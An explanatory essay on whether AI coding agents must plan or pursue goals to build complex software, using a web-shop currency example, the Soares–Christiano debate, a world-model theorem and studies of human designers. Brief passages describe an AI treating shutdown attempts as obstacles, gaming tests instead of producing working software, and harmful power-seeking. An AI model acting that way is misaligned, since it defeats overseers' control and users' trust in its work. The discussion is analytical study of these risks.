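# Whether writing complex software requires goal-directed planning by AI coding agents

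## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI coding agent is a computer system that reads, edits and runs software on a person's behalf, with a language model choosing each step. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Writers on AI disagree about what an agent needs to build large software. Some, including the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, hold that it must pursue goals, which involves setting itself intermediate targets, testing guesses about what went wrong and recovering from setbacks. Others hold that an agent can build such software without doing any of this, if it has a fixed sequence of steps, a very large number of attempts, feedback from tests or direction from a person. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it comes from people using words such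 as "agent", "plan" and "requires" to mean different things.

A small web shop sells mugs in euros, and its owner now wants to take dollars too. The database stores each price as a bare number. The product page, cart, discount codes, card payment requests, invoices, refund button and monthly sales report all treat that number as euros. The most important choice is whether to record which currency the customer paid in with each order. If the shop doesn't, everything works on launch day, but three weeks later a refund pays out the wrong sum.

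A completion tool would help with this job a few lines at a time. The programmer opens the file that formats prices and starts typing a function that takes an amount and a currency, and the tool proposes the rest. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* contrasts coding agents with inline assistants like this, which see only the current file. The programmer has to consider whether the refund code needs a change too. The completion tool is a non-agentic tool, meaning one that returns code or advice on request and leaves the next step to a person or a fixed program.

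A fixed pipeline is a sequence of model calls whose order people set in advance. For the shop, one call might list the files that deal with money, another might write an edit for each file on the list, and an ordinary program might then run the tests and throw out the edits that fail. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls systems like this "workflows". The pipeline would go through the same steps to fix a spelling mistake as to add a currency. If the first call leaves the refund code off the list, the omission will go uncorrected unless the designers included a later step to check for missing files.

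A coding agent might search for the euro sign, open the files it finds, change the cart, run the tests, see the invoice test fail, read the invoice code and come across the refund function on the way. Nobody laid down that order. (It might also miss the refund function and stop.)

### The loop and the program around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. Everything that happens to the shop's files happens through the scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both call this layer the "harness". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's family of coding agents. With the shop as the job, the steps are these:

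1. The scaffold builds a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the folder the agent is working in, and the owner's request.
2. The model produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that searches every file for the euro sign.
3. If the model has asked for a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again.
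4. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool request in it. The scaffold treats that message as the end of the turn.

So the model also determines when the job is finished, although developers often add a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

According to Bolin, Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the scaffold resends the conversation each time, including the model's earlier reasoning (partly in encrypted form). The full record of one run, with every action, result and piece of written reasoning, is the run's trajectory. Suppose the model decides at step 5 that orders must store their currency, and acts on this at step 60. Either it got the decision from that record or from the files, or it worked it out again. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and a good plan can be lost partway through the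 run. Anthropic warns that the summaries in its own product can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the same kind of loop from a programmer's terminal. Anthropic describes three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, acting, and verifying the result. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant files, and then run the tests again. The user can interrupt at any point. Both products also support written plans, through a plan mode in Claude Code and a plan-updating tool in Codex.

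Devin, from the company Cognition, is older than either. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, claimed that Devin could "plan and execute complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions", using a command line, a code editor and a browser. Cognition's current documentation, *Introducing Devin*, gives a more modest rule of thumb that if the customer could do the job in three hours, Devin most likely can. It advises customers to state what counts as complete, make the result easy to check, and break harder tasks into well-scoped steps. A customer who follows this advice has done part of the planning before Devin starts.

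These are companies describing their own products. Anthropic's statement that Claude "decides what each step requires" is good evidence about who controls the next step, but much weaker evidence about whether the model considered later steps.

Every version of the shop job involves tests. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the software on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. For example, two 15-dollar mugs in a cart must come to 30 dollars. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate program, and in this field it is usually a test suite. Hidden tests are tests that the people who set a task keep from the agent while it works, in order to catch code that passes the visible tests but handles little else. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, uses hidden tests.

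### Agent, planning, goal

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an LLM (large language model) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal adds little to this definition, since Willison explains that it reflects the fact that the loop has a stopping condition. *AgentStepper* (2026), a paper about a debugger for coding agents, has a stricter definition, in which the program must rely on a model "to autonomously plan and execute a sequence of actions". This makes it true by definition that coding agents plan, without showing anything about software. It is better to define a coding agent by the loop alone, as a language model that chooses an action (read, edit, run), gets the result and chooses again until it stops, because this leaves the question of whether it plans to be answered with evidence.

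Planning means choosing present actions for their expected effect on later steps. A programmer who adds a currency column to the orders table today because refunds will need it is planning. Lookahead is more demanding because it requires comparing the future consequences of several options before acting. A programmer choosing between converting prices at checkout and keeping two price lists uses lookahead if they work out how each option would affect refunds and the sales report before changing any code. A programmer who considers only one option, and chooses it for the sake of later steps, is planning without lookahead.

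A reactive agent picks its next action from the current state and the latest feedback, without lookahead. For example, it changes the cart, sees the invoice test fail, fixes the invoice, and then sees the next failure. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry, calls this cycle of thinking, acting and observing "reactive planning" and describes its perspective as local and short-sighted. It may not count as planning under the narrower definition above. An agent loop can run with or without lookahead, so the same sequence of commands could come from a model that predicted the refund problem or from one that ran into it.

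Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that keeps reaching the same outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles, regardless of the internal process. A thermostat does this without planning. It returns a room to 20 degrees from above or below, with the window open or shut. A textbook definition by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, which Willison has collected, even counts thermostats as agents, along with worms, companies and countries. A coding agent that ends up with working dollar prices from many different starting versions of the shop has likewise shown goal-directed behaviour, but this leaves open how it works internally.

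Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this sort in a much simpler world. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved square by square through a grid with walls towards a goal square. Reflecting, rotating and transposing the grids, and swapping start and goal, produced no statistically significant change in performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in all 100 runs. Fetching the key is a subgoal there, an intermediate result that the agent pursues because a later result depends on it. When the team removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The door therefore seems to be only part of the reason the model fetched the key, which the runs with a door could not have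 shown on their own. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests need support from an examination of the model's internals. They also point out that a failure can come from a lack of skill as easily as from the lack of a goal. Both cautions apply to coding agents too, although a code base is very different from a grid that the model can see in full.

### Three claims that people run together

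The weakest claim is that planning must happen somewhere in the whole system, including the people involved. In the shop example, the owner, the designer of the pipeline, or whoever wrote a refund test years ago may have done all the planning. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, takes a similarly wide view by treating planning as a form of "harness control" and not just an ability of the model.

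A stronger claim is that the AI itself must plan. This could mean that it must be capable of agentic planning, or that such planning must drive its behaviour in a given case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where agentic planning means searching over plans, choosing between them by some criteria, and carrying them out. A model might be able to write an excellent migration plan for the shop when asked, but still produce its edits some other way.

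The strongest claim is that the AI must have goals of its own. Willison denies that present agents have any. He writes that people can form their own goals and intentions and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort", but he offers this as an observation about the technology and reports no experiment. "Of its own" can also mean more than one thing. An agent that works towards dollar prices because the owner asked, and drops the project when the owner cancels it, has a goal in a weak sense. If it carried on after the cancellation, it would have one in a much stronger sense. Carlsmith's framework covers the weak sense, because his argument requires that the AI cares enough about some outcome, even if it cares only because the outcome helps with something else.

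Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. He lists planning capability and planning-driven behaviour among the prerequisites, and he expects developers to want both, since customers will want to say "do this week-long coding project" and leave. If writing large software does require an AI that plans, an AI that can write it will meet some of the prerequisites. Harmful power-seeking would also require the system to care about outcomes over a long enough period, and to be in circumstances where taking power is the better option by its own standards.

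### Three senses of "requires"

In the strict sense, a job requires planning if nothing could do it without planning. The claim that writing complex software requires the AI to plan is almost certainly false in this sense, because a program is a finite string of characters. A machine that writes out every possible string, shortest first, will eventually reach a correct program without planning, and a good enough verifier will recognise it. In practice, the machine would never finish. With 95 printable characters, there are 95^1000, or about 10^1978, strings of length 1,000, and the changes to the shop would likely be longer than that.

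So people usually mean that doing the job without planning would take far more resources, which may be true of some jobs and not others. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises starting with the simplest solution, using workflows for well-defined tasks, and saving agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound. In 2025 figures quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents about fifteen times as many. But without an agent, a person has to spend hours writing the specification or designing the pipeline, and a comparison that leaves out those hours understates the resources that simpler methods require.

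Competition could make planning required in a third sense. Two methods might both add support for dollars to the shop at an acceptable cost, but customers might still buy the one that needs less instruction, until hardly anyone sells the other. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, groups the incentives to build planning systems under usefulness, available techniques and byproducts of sophistication. The last category means that planning could also appear in a system without any job requiring it, because training a capable model tends to produce it.

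A claim about planning is clearer when it states which sense of planning it means. If a pipeline repaired bugs as well as an agent does, that would show that the AI need not choose its own next step to repair those bugs. It would not show whether the designers had done the planning instead, whether a model inside the pipeline planned during a single call, or which product would win customers.

### Where the planning can sit

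For the shop, the thought that an order must remember its currency could enter in any of these places:

- The person's specification. The owner, or a programmer on the owner's behalf, writes in the request that each order should store its currency.
- The scaffold, if its designers built in a step that looks for every stored amount of money before any editing starts.
- The test suite. Someone who once wrote a test for refunds has already thought about refunds, and a test that pays in dollars and asks for the money back turns that thought into an error message at the right moment. The agent then needs only to react.
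- The model's written reasoning. The model works out the refund problem in text before it edits, or keeps a to-do list. A plan in this form, or in a prompt or a file, is an explicit plan.
- The model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each token. Latent planning is an internal representation of a later output that causes that output and shapes what the model writes before it. It need not leave any trace in the text.

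Several of these can be at work in one run, and working dollar prices are consistent with all of them. To judge a method of producing software, we therefore have to find where its planning happened, by asking who or what decided that each order must store its currency and whether the job would still have succeeded without that contribution.

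## The argument that long software projects require goal-directed behaviour

AI safety researchers had expected advanced AI to pursue goals, but language models did not seem to want anything, and people were asking when the researchers would change their minds. Nate Soares replied in 2023 that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as "novel large-scale engineering projects" or writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He claimed that these two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". If so, the models' apparent lack of wants was not evidence against the researchers' prediction, because the advanced systems it described did not exist yet.

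### Soares's argument step by step

Soares wrote the argument as loose prose and called it vague himself. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A long task means getting a large and only partly visible world into one particular state. For the mug shop, this is a state in which dollars work in every cart, invoice and refund.
2. Surprises come up along the way, and nobody can list them all beforehand.
3. To finish, the system has to get past each surprise and turn back towards the same target. If it went after a different target each time, it would not reliably reach the one it started with.
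4. If a system brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, it "wants" that outcome in what Soares calls the behaviourist sense. He makes no claim about feelings, or about anything else inside the system.

It follows that a system that gets better at long tasks will also show more wanting. He writes that to imagine the success without the wants is "to imagine a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

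Soares illustrates the fourth step with a blender, an example he credits to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might well start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and thinks a chess program already has some because it reaches checkmate however the opponent moves. A critic answered that the program does nothing if the opponent flips the board over. Who is right depends on how wide a range of obstacles one counts. Similarly, a coding agent could be very persistent in fixing failing tests but do nothing when the owner closes the terminal.

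The fourth step is a definition of wanting, which in this sense means goal-directed behaviour. The third step nearly follows from the word "reliably", and Soares says the whole connection feels almost tautological to him. Most of the factual content is therefore in the second step and in an unstated assumption that the AI, rather than a person or the scaffold, has to deal with the surprises.

Soares defended the second step in an earlier comment with the example of a system that runs biology experiments. A plan written in advance would need a branch for every possible result, and more for the results of each follow-up experiment. Suppose the currency job has 30 points where one of two results can occur, each requiring a different next step. A complete advance plan would need 2^30 branches, a little over a billion, while a system that waits for each result would deal with only 30. Soares adds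 that a surprising result often calls for rethinking the problem, and that an advance planner would have to do this rethinking even for results that never occur.

This is a strong argument against complete advance plans, but a reactive agent also deals with the 30 results as they come. If it keeps arriving at working dollar prices, it wants them in Soares's sense, much as a thermostat wants 20 degrees. So his conclusion, even if correct, is about goal-directed behaviour and does not establish that the agent compares future consequences before it acts.

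Soares also claims, with even less argument by his own account, that an AI need not want what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. He expects something similar in AI, and warns that a system good at getting past obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. A coding agent that aims to pass the tests instead of producing working software would be a mild example of pursuing the wrong target. But the main argument can be right even if this claim is wrong, since an agent might persist with dollar prices simply because the owner asked for them.

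### Which kind of wanting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but thought Soares had overstated the link between wanting things and doing long tasks. He argued that a system trained to get high reward across a wide variety of contexts is likely to want reward, or something that consistently went along with it, and that task length has no special role in this. He also thought people who had expected AI systems to become agents should already be changing their minds to some extent, because they were getting better at increasingly long tasks without that having been shown. He asked which engineering project an AI would be unable to do before it wanted things, and suspected the answer would be something on the scale of going to the moon.

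Christiano's main objection is that Soares switches between two senses of "want". A language model asked how to achieve X despite certain obstacles will propose ways around them, and with tools it will often achieve X. By Soares's definition, such a system already wants X. But the user can make it want something else by changing the prompt, whereas arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control or test what it wants.

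To tell them apart, he also proposed taking a system that is good at identifying which action would produce the most X and asking it about Y. If it does equally well, it may just have a good procedure for working out cause and effect, with no goal of producing X. The shop's owner could run a version of this test by cancelling the dollar project halfway through, asking for Swiss francs instead, and checking whether later edits still favour dollars.

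Other participants asked whether a long project could run entirely on such questions, with the model giving only the best next action each time. One of them imagined training an AI for six-month objectives by having a person rate each hour of its work on how good the actions look for the objective. The AI would then probably aim for the rater's approval rather than the outcome six months away. The same participant conceded that this might perform much worse than training on final results. Soares had partly answered the question in an earlier comment, where he considered an advice-giving system that needs real-time observations and returns one action that nobody can interpret. He thought that calling this system an "oracle" only gives people false reassurance, and that it still has to be aligned.

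This exchange illustrates the difference between the model and the system around it. A model might have no goal that lasts from one call to the next, while a scaffold that keeps prompting it for ways to get closer to dollar prices pursues that goal very persistently. One participant compared the model to a calculator, which is still a tool inside a larger machine that maximises something. Another compared it to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. (Someone objected that employees do want things, such as to satisfy their managers.) On this view, people can get long-term results from a system whose least understood part, the language model, has no long-term aims.

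The participant who offered the employee comparison attached a condition. The safety of the arrangement would go if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which means training by reward, and not from imitating people or from a process that engineers designed. That weakens the reply for any coding agent whose developer trains it heavily by rewarding finished jobs. The participant with the calculator comparison saw a different danger, which is that harder problems create pressure to let the whole system handle more of its own obstacles. This could produce a dangerous system even if nobody ever trained a model with goals. (It resembles the pressure that Gwern Branwen describes when he argues that agents will beat tools, which Eric Drexler doubts.)

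A defender of Soares's argument answered that wants that come from a prompt are still wants. He thought that a suitably trained and scaffolded language model already wanted things to some degree, and that future systems would be further along the same spectrum. He was defending only the claim that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and he left for later the question of whether people can see and control the wants. He agreed that a system would be much safer if its written reasoning showed what it wanted.

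Soares's claim survives Christiano's objection if it is about the whole system and "wants" is used only in the defined sense. Read this way, it is much weaker than the claim that an AI must have goals of its own.

### Design tasks and goals that carry over

Another objection is that Soares's account holds for tasks in which events keep interfering, but not for design. A capable enough model might design a rocket ship in a single pass, the way a chatbot answers a question. Human engineers would then handle the surprises by studying the design, perhaps building prototypes, discovering what they had left out of the specification, and asking again with a better one. The objector expected Yudkowsky to reply that engineers design by trying things, seeing them fail and changing them, so design has the same structure as any other task with obstacles. The objector found this less convincing as language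 models got better at reasoning, because a large enough network might learn to do directly what people can only do by reflection.

Writing software involves both design and steering. Writing a function that converts and formats prices from a full specification is almost entirely design. Steering makes up nearly all of the work when moving a live shop's orders to a new database layout while customers keep ordering and old records turn out to have missing fields.

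In a related exchange, one participant suggested that a very good predictor could supply the whole design of a fusion power plant, including the project management, without wanting anything. Another replied that such a predictor would have to anticipate the obstacles, perhaps by doing the same thinking as an agent inside some kind of simulation. They concluded that behaviourist wanting may be the wrong property to look at, since it depends on how the AI is connected to the world and not on how it thinks. Similarly, a model that writes a correct 5,000-line program in one reply has shown no recovery from obstacles, but may have done a great deal of planning.

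One critic predicted that AIs would be able to do long tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The critic was not denying that an AI could work towards a particular ending in a particular book. Another participant described this as the difference between being able to pursue goals and having a goal. Christiano had already remarked that foreshadowing need not be hard, since the writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and refer to the note when writing the earlier chapters.

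The critic gave probabilities for a more specific version. They thought there was a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs would be able to write novels that blinded judges prefer to a random novel from a typical American bookstore at least half the time. If that happened, they thought there was an 85% chance that it would be possible with AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4". But nobody had a measure of how tool-like a system is, so the critic suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate it. A respondent thought that defining the term was almost the whole disagreement and would take substantial scientific progress. The same problem arises in software, because a finished program is evidence of an AI's ability but doesn't show whether the AI would pursue anything similar in another setting.

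### A theorem about agents and world models

Soares's argument is informal, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related mathematical result. Under certain assumptions, an agent cannot be good at many multi-step goals without having learned a model of how its environment works. The paper defines this world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that an agent could manage without such a model by using the world as its own best model.

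Their assumptions are these:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see its state in full, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, with no randomness.
- Goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach this state eventually, then that one at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n.
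- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. The number δ is its failure rate.

The proof recovers the world model by giving the agent either-or goals and recording its choices. Suppose an unreliable software test has a 0.3 chance of passing each time the agent reruns it, and this chance is the unknown to be recovered. The agent's goal is either to take action A first and then see at most k passes in 100 reruns, or to take action B first and then see more than k passes. The agent cannot influence the test, so it can only pick the likelier option. A good agent will choose B when k is small and switch to A when k is around 30, so an observer can estimate the pass rate from the agent's choices alone.

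If P is the true probability, n is the depth of the goals and δ is the agent's failure rate, the error of the estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. An agent that handles deeper goals well therefore has a more accurate model that can be recovered from its choices. Even with a high failure rate, the bound approaches zero as the depth increases. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all goals that concern only the next step while its choices give no information about the probabilities.

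They also tried the method on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the last assumption because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

Software projects fit these assumptions poorly. An agent sees only the files it opens, other programmers change the code while it works, and some actions, such as refunding a customer, can't be undone. Language models also usually generate text with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents whose actions are partly random and to environments that agents see only in part. For partly random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, and the error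 guarantee is weaker. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough for the result to hold. The environment still has to be finite, with fixed probabilities and no irreversible steps.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent looks ahead. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose someone worked out the best action for every goal and every history up to some length, and stored the answers in a table. An agent that only read the table would pass the either-or test on every goal it covers, and an observer could recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. But the agent would not compare possible futures when it acted, because whoever computed the table had already done so. Training could do something similar to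 a neural network by strengthening habits whose later effects were good. A reactive agent could therefore contain a world model in this sense, provided it does well at goals with many steps.

The theorem also leaves open where goals come from. The agent in it receives each goal from outside and does about equally well with any of them, much like the system Christiano describes, which answers as well about Y as about X. The result supports the view that broad competence at long tasks requires knowledge of consequences, but not the view that it requires a goal the agent would keep if its user changed the request.

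### What each side would expect to see in coding agents

Neither side listed predictions about coding agents, so these have to be inferred from their arguments. The obvious test is to create an obstacle in the middle of a job, such as by deleting a library or making a tool return errors, and measure how well the agent recovers. Soares would expect the agents that finish the longest jobs to recover best. If an agent finished many long and troublesome projects but lost track of its task whenever an experimenter planted an obstacle, that would be strong evidence against his view. But Christiano also expects agents to get around obstacles, so good recovery would not show which of them is right.

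A more informative test would compare jobs of equal length with different numbers of surprises. Renaming a field in 2,000 files by a known rule is long but predictable, and Soares's argument gives little reason to think that it needs persistence. Moving live payments to a new system is less predictable. If he is right, methods that produce code in one pass should fall behind goal-directed ones as surprises increase, even if the amount of code stays the same. Those who separate design from steering would expect one-pass methods to keep up for longer, with people revising the specification between attempts.

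Christiano's view predicts that an agent given a new instruction in the middle of a run will switch to it, and that the old target will have little effect on what it does next. Soares's further claim, about wants that differ from what people asked for, predicts that the same unrequested tendency will appear across unrelated jobs and under different prompts. Varying the scaffold would test the view that the goal lies in the surrounding system. If that view is right, the same model should lose most of its persistence when the scaffold stops restating the target. If the persistence remains, it comes from the model.

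None of these tests would detect lookahead, since a reactive agent with good feedback could do well on all of them. A better test would use cases where feedback comes too late to help, like the shop's wrong refund three weeks after launch. If the AI itself must plan, only agents that look ahead would store each order's currency before anything went wrong, whereas if feedback is enough, a reactive agent would do equally well as soon as a person added a refund test.

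## What building and debugging multi-file software demands

The shop's wrong refund is hard to prevent because three weeks pass between the mistake and its effect. Most mistakes in the same job would show up much sooner, some within seconds. So how far ahead an agent has to think depends on which part of the work it is doing.

### Dependencies and interfaces

One file depends on another if it works correctly only when the other does. Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, recommend recording these dependencies in a grid, where the entry for programs A and B is true if A depends on B. In the mug shop, the invoice depends on the discount rules, the tax rules and the currency conversion, and the monthly sales report depends on the invoices. A mistake in the conversion can therefore make the sales report wrong even if the report's own file is correct. With 200 files there are 39,800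 possible dependencies of one file on another. Very few of these will exist, and the difficulty is finding the ones that matter for the change at hand.

A module is a unit of the program that one person or team can work on, and its interface is the part that other modules may rely on. Parnas and Clements include in an interface's specification the functions that other modules can call, the values to pass to them, their visible effects, limits on timing and accuracy, and what counts as an error. They leave out everything else so that people can work on different modules independently.

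Suppose the shop has a function that returns an order's total as a bare number, and twelve other files call it. A programmer could make it return an amount together with a currency. All twelve files would break, and in many programming languages a type checker (a program that looks for mismatched kinds of values before the software runs) would list every one. The programmer could instead keep the bare number and let it mean dollars for some orders and euros for others. This would cause no errors in the type checker, because both are still plain numbers, but the sales report would add dollars to euros. The first change causes more errors immediately but needs much less foresight afterwards, because the type checker's errors identify each file that needs an edit.

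### Choices that are costly to undo

Programmers can easily reverse most edits to code because version control software keeps the earlier versions. Mistakes in stored data are harder to fix. If the shop takes 600 orders before anyone notices that it isn't storing the currency, adding the missing column takes a few minutes but leaves 600 blanks, which the card company's records might fill after some days of work. Decisions about interfaces that outsiders use are also hard to reverse. If customers' accounting programs read the shop's invoices, the shop can't edit those programs when it changes the invoice format.

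Looking ahead also takes work. Parnas and Clements point out that nobody can make everything in a system equally easy to change, and want the requirements to list the likely changes. The computer scientist Peter Naur explains in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers have to design, implement, test and describe each piece of flexibility they build in, while its usefulness depends entirely on future events. Suppose preparing for a problem takes L hours, the problem would otherwise occur with probability p, and repairing it would take R hours. Preparing saves time on average if p × R is greater than L. If storing the currency takes half an hour and reconstructing it later takes 40 hours, storing it saves time on average as long as the chance of needing it is above 1 in 80. Preparing for a tenth currency that the owner may never accept could easily fail the same test.

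### Requirements that no test states

Even a large test suite leaves many questions open, such as whether a refund should use the exchange rate from the day of purchase or the day of the refund, or whether a discount code worth 10 euros takes 10 dollars off a dollar order. Parnas and Clements write that the people who commission software usually don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the developers everything they do know. They add that most requirements documents ignore partial failures and leave those decisions to the programmer. In the shop, for example, somebody has to decide what happens if the card company takes the money but the connection drops before the shop saves the order.

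An agent could choose a reasonable answer to each of these questions, pass every test, and still build something the owner didn't want. Running the tests more often wouldn't help, so the agent would have to ask the owner or work out the answers from the shop's goals.

### A wrong invoice total

Suppose the shop now accepts dollars, and a customer complains about an invoice. The exchange rate is 1.20 dollars to the euro, so a mug that costs €12.50 costs $15, and the customer's two mugs should come to $30. The invoice total is $36. Prices already include a 20% tax, and delivery is free for orders above €20. A programmer thinks of three possible causes, each in a different file:

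- The currency file converts a total that is already in dollars, and 30 × 1.20 is 36.
- The delivery file ignores the free-delivery rule and adds the usual charge of €5, or $6.
- The tax file adds the 20% tax a second time, and 30 × 1.20 is again 36.

Repeating the order would confirm the fault but wouldn't help the programmer choose between the causes. Before running anything else, the programmer works out what each cause would do to some other orders:

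| Test order | Correct total | Second conversion | Delivery charge | Second tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugs, in dollars | $30 | $36 | $36 | $36 |
| Four mugs, in dollars | $60 | $72 | $66 | $72 |
| Four mugs, in euros | €50 | €50 | €55 | €60 |

The euro order is the best experiment because each of the three causes predicts a different total, so the result would leave only one possible cause. If the causes are equally likely, the four-mug order in dollars would leave an average of 5/3. Choosing a test this way is lookahead, though only by one step.

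The euro invoice comes to €50, which suggests the bug is in the currency file. The programmer edits that file to skip any total marked as dollars and runs the original order again, but the total is still $36.

The fix may have failed because the total loses its dollar mark before it reaches the currency file. Or the programmer may have concluded too much from the euro order, which showed only that the delivery and tax files work for euros. One of them could still go wrong for dollars. The next test therefore has to be a dollar order in which the exchange rate and the tax no longer have the same effect. On a test copy of the shop, the programmer sets the rate to 1.50 and orders four mugs, which should cost $75. A second conversion would raise the total to $112.50, a delivery charge would raise it to $82.50, and a second tax would raise it to $90.

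The total is $90. In the tax file, the programmer finds a rule that adds tax to every order not in euros, presumably because its author assumed that foreign prices exclude tax. With the rule removed, the original invoice comes to $30.

The programmer still has to remove the failed fix from the currency file, where it would confuse the next person to read it, and check with the owner that dollar prices are meant to include tax. A much worse repair would also have given the right total for the original order. Subtracting $6 from every dollar invoice gives $30 for two mugs, but it gives $66 for four instead of $60.

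With so few files that could contain the bug, the programmer could have tried a fix in each one and rerun the order each time, which would have been about as quick. Choosing experiments by their predicted results saves more time when dozens of files could be at fault, or when each test takes an hour.

### Finding the faulty change by halving

A programmer can eliminate some hypotheses without thinking about causes. Suppose the invoices were once right, and one of the 1,024 changes made since then introduced the fault. Bisection starts by testing the version after change 512. If that version has the fault, the change that caused it is among the first 512, and otherwise it is among the last 512. The next test halves the remaining group. Since 2^10 is 1,024, ten tests leave a single change, and twenty would be enough for a million.

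Git, a version control program, can run this search by itself once someone gives it a test. It has no information about taxes or mugs, and it doesn't compare possible futures. People already worked out that halving is efficient, and everyone who runs the command benefits from their reasoning.

Bisection relies on the fault staying in place once it appears and on the test giving the right answer every time. If the test were wrong 5% of the time, the chance of ten right answers in a row would be about 60%, and a single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. Each version also has to be able to run the test, but versions from before the shop took dollars can't produce a dollar invoice. At best, bisection would identify the change that added the tax rule. Deciding whether the rule was a mistake would still require knowing what the owner wanted.

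### How people design software

Several small studies suggest that human programmers don't follow a complete plan when they build complex software. Raymonde Guindon asked three experienced programmers to think aloud while designing software for scheduling elevators, then analysed what they said. *PLIERS* (2019), a paper on programming language design, briefly describes this method. *Assessing the cognitive consequences of the object-oriented approach*, a survey, lists Guindon's work among the studies that found software design to be "opportunistic", meaning that designers often take up whatever part of the problem a new observation makes attractive, instead of the next part of a plan.

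Willemien Visser, who studied designers at work, observed a professional programmer for four weeks. The programmer worked both from the general design down to details and from details up. He found it very hard to think aloud while solving problems, which limits what anyone can conclude about his reasoning. Visser (2007) explains in *Dynamic aspects of individual design activities* that this was one of three studies that followed an industrial project through consecutive stages. Mechanical designers first specified what the control software for a machine should do, then a software engineer designed it, and finally a team tested it and redesigned parts of it. One mechanical designer kept switching between two phases of the machine's operations. Specifying an operation in the first phase often reminded him of an omission or error in the matching operation in the second.

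Visser analysed 15 studies of design and concluded that even designers who remember a suitable plan will often do something else if it takes less mental effort at that moment. Visser (1994), in *Organisation of design activities*, calls this criterion "cognitive economy" and applies it to experts doing routine work too. The explanation is that experts can find their way back to the plan later, so they lose little by leaving it.

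*Designing as Construction of Representations* (2007) quotes a 1991 paper by Davies that describes program design as "broadly top-down with opportunistic local episodes", nearly the reverse of Visser's view. Programming style may also matter. The survey cites two studies in which designers using an object-oriented style, which organises a program around units that combine data and functions, worked more top-down than those using a procedural style. The studies' samples are too small to settle how often programmers depart from their plans. Visser says that observation is expensive, usually covers only a few designers, and generally needs independent validation.

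The studies are evidence against the idea that complex software needs a complete plan in advance, but they don't show that the programmers were merely reactive. Visser's designers compared the effort required by several possible actions, some of which came from plans. Visser also quotes Green, who wrote in 1980 that good programmers leap ahead "from stepping stone to stepping stone, following a vision of the final program". Someone who works this way may have no fixed order of steps but still needs to keep the final program in mind.

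Finished projects usually look more orderly than this, and Parnas and Clements offer a reason, based on experience rather than a study. They argue that no software project proceeds rationally from requirements to code, partly because many details emerge only during implementation, and some of these invalidate the design and force the developers to backtrack. But they recommend writing the documents as if the project had gone in the ideal order, much as mathematicians publish a polished proof rather than the search that led to it, because later readers want to understand the program, not relive its discovery. A neat design document is therefore poor evidence that its developers planned neatly.

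Their documents differ from the ideal ones only in that they also record each alternative the developers rejected, and why. The developers can then look up the reasons for their decisions months or even hours later.

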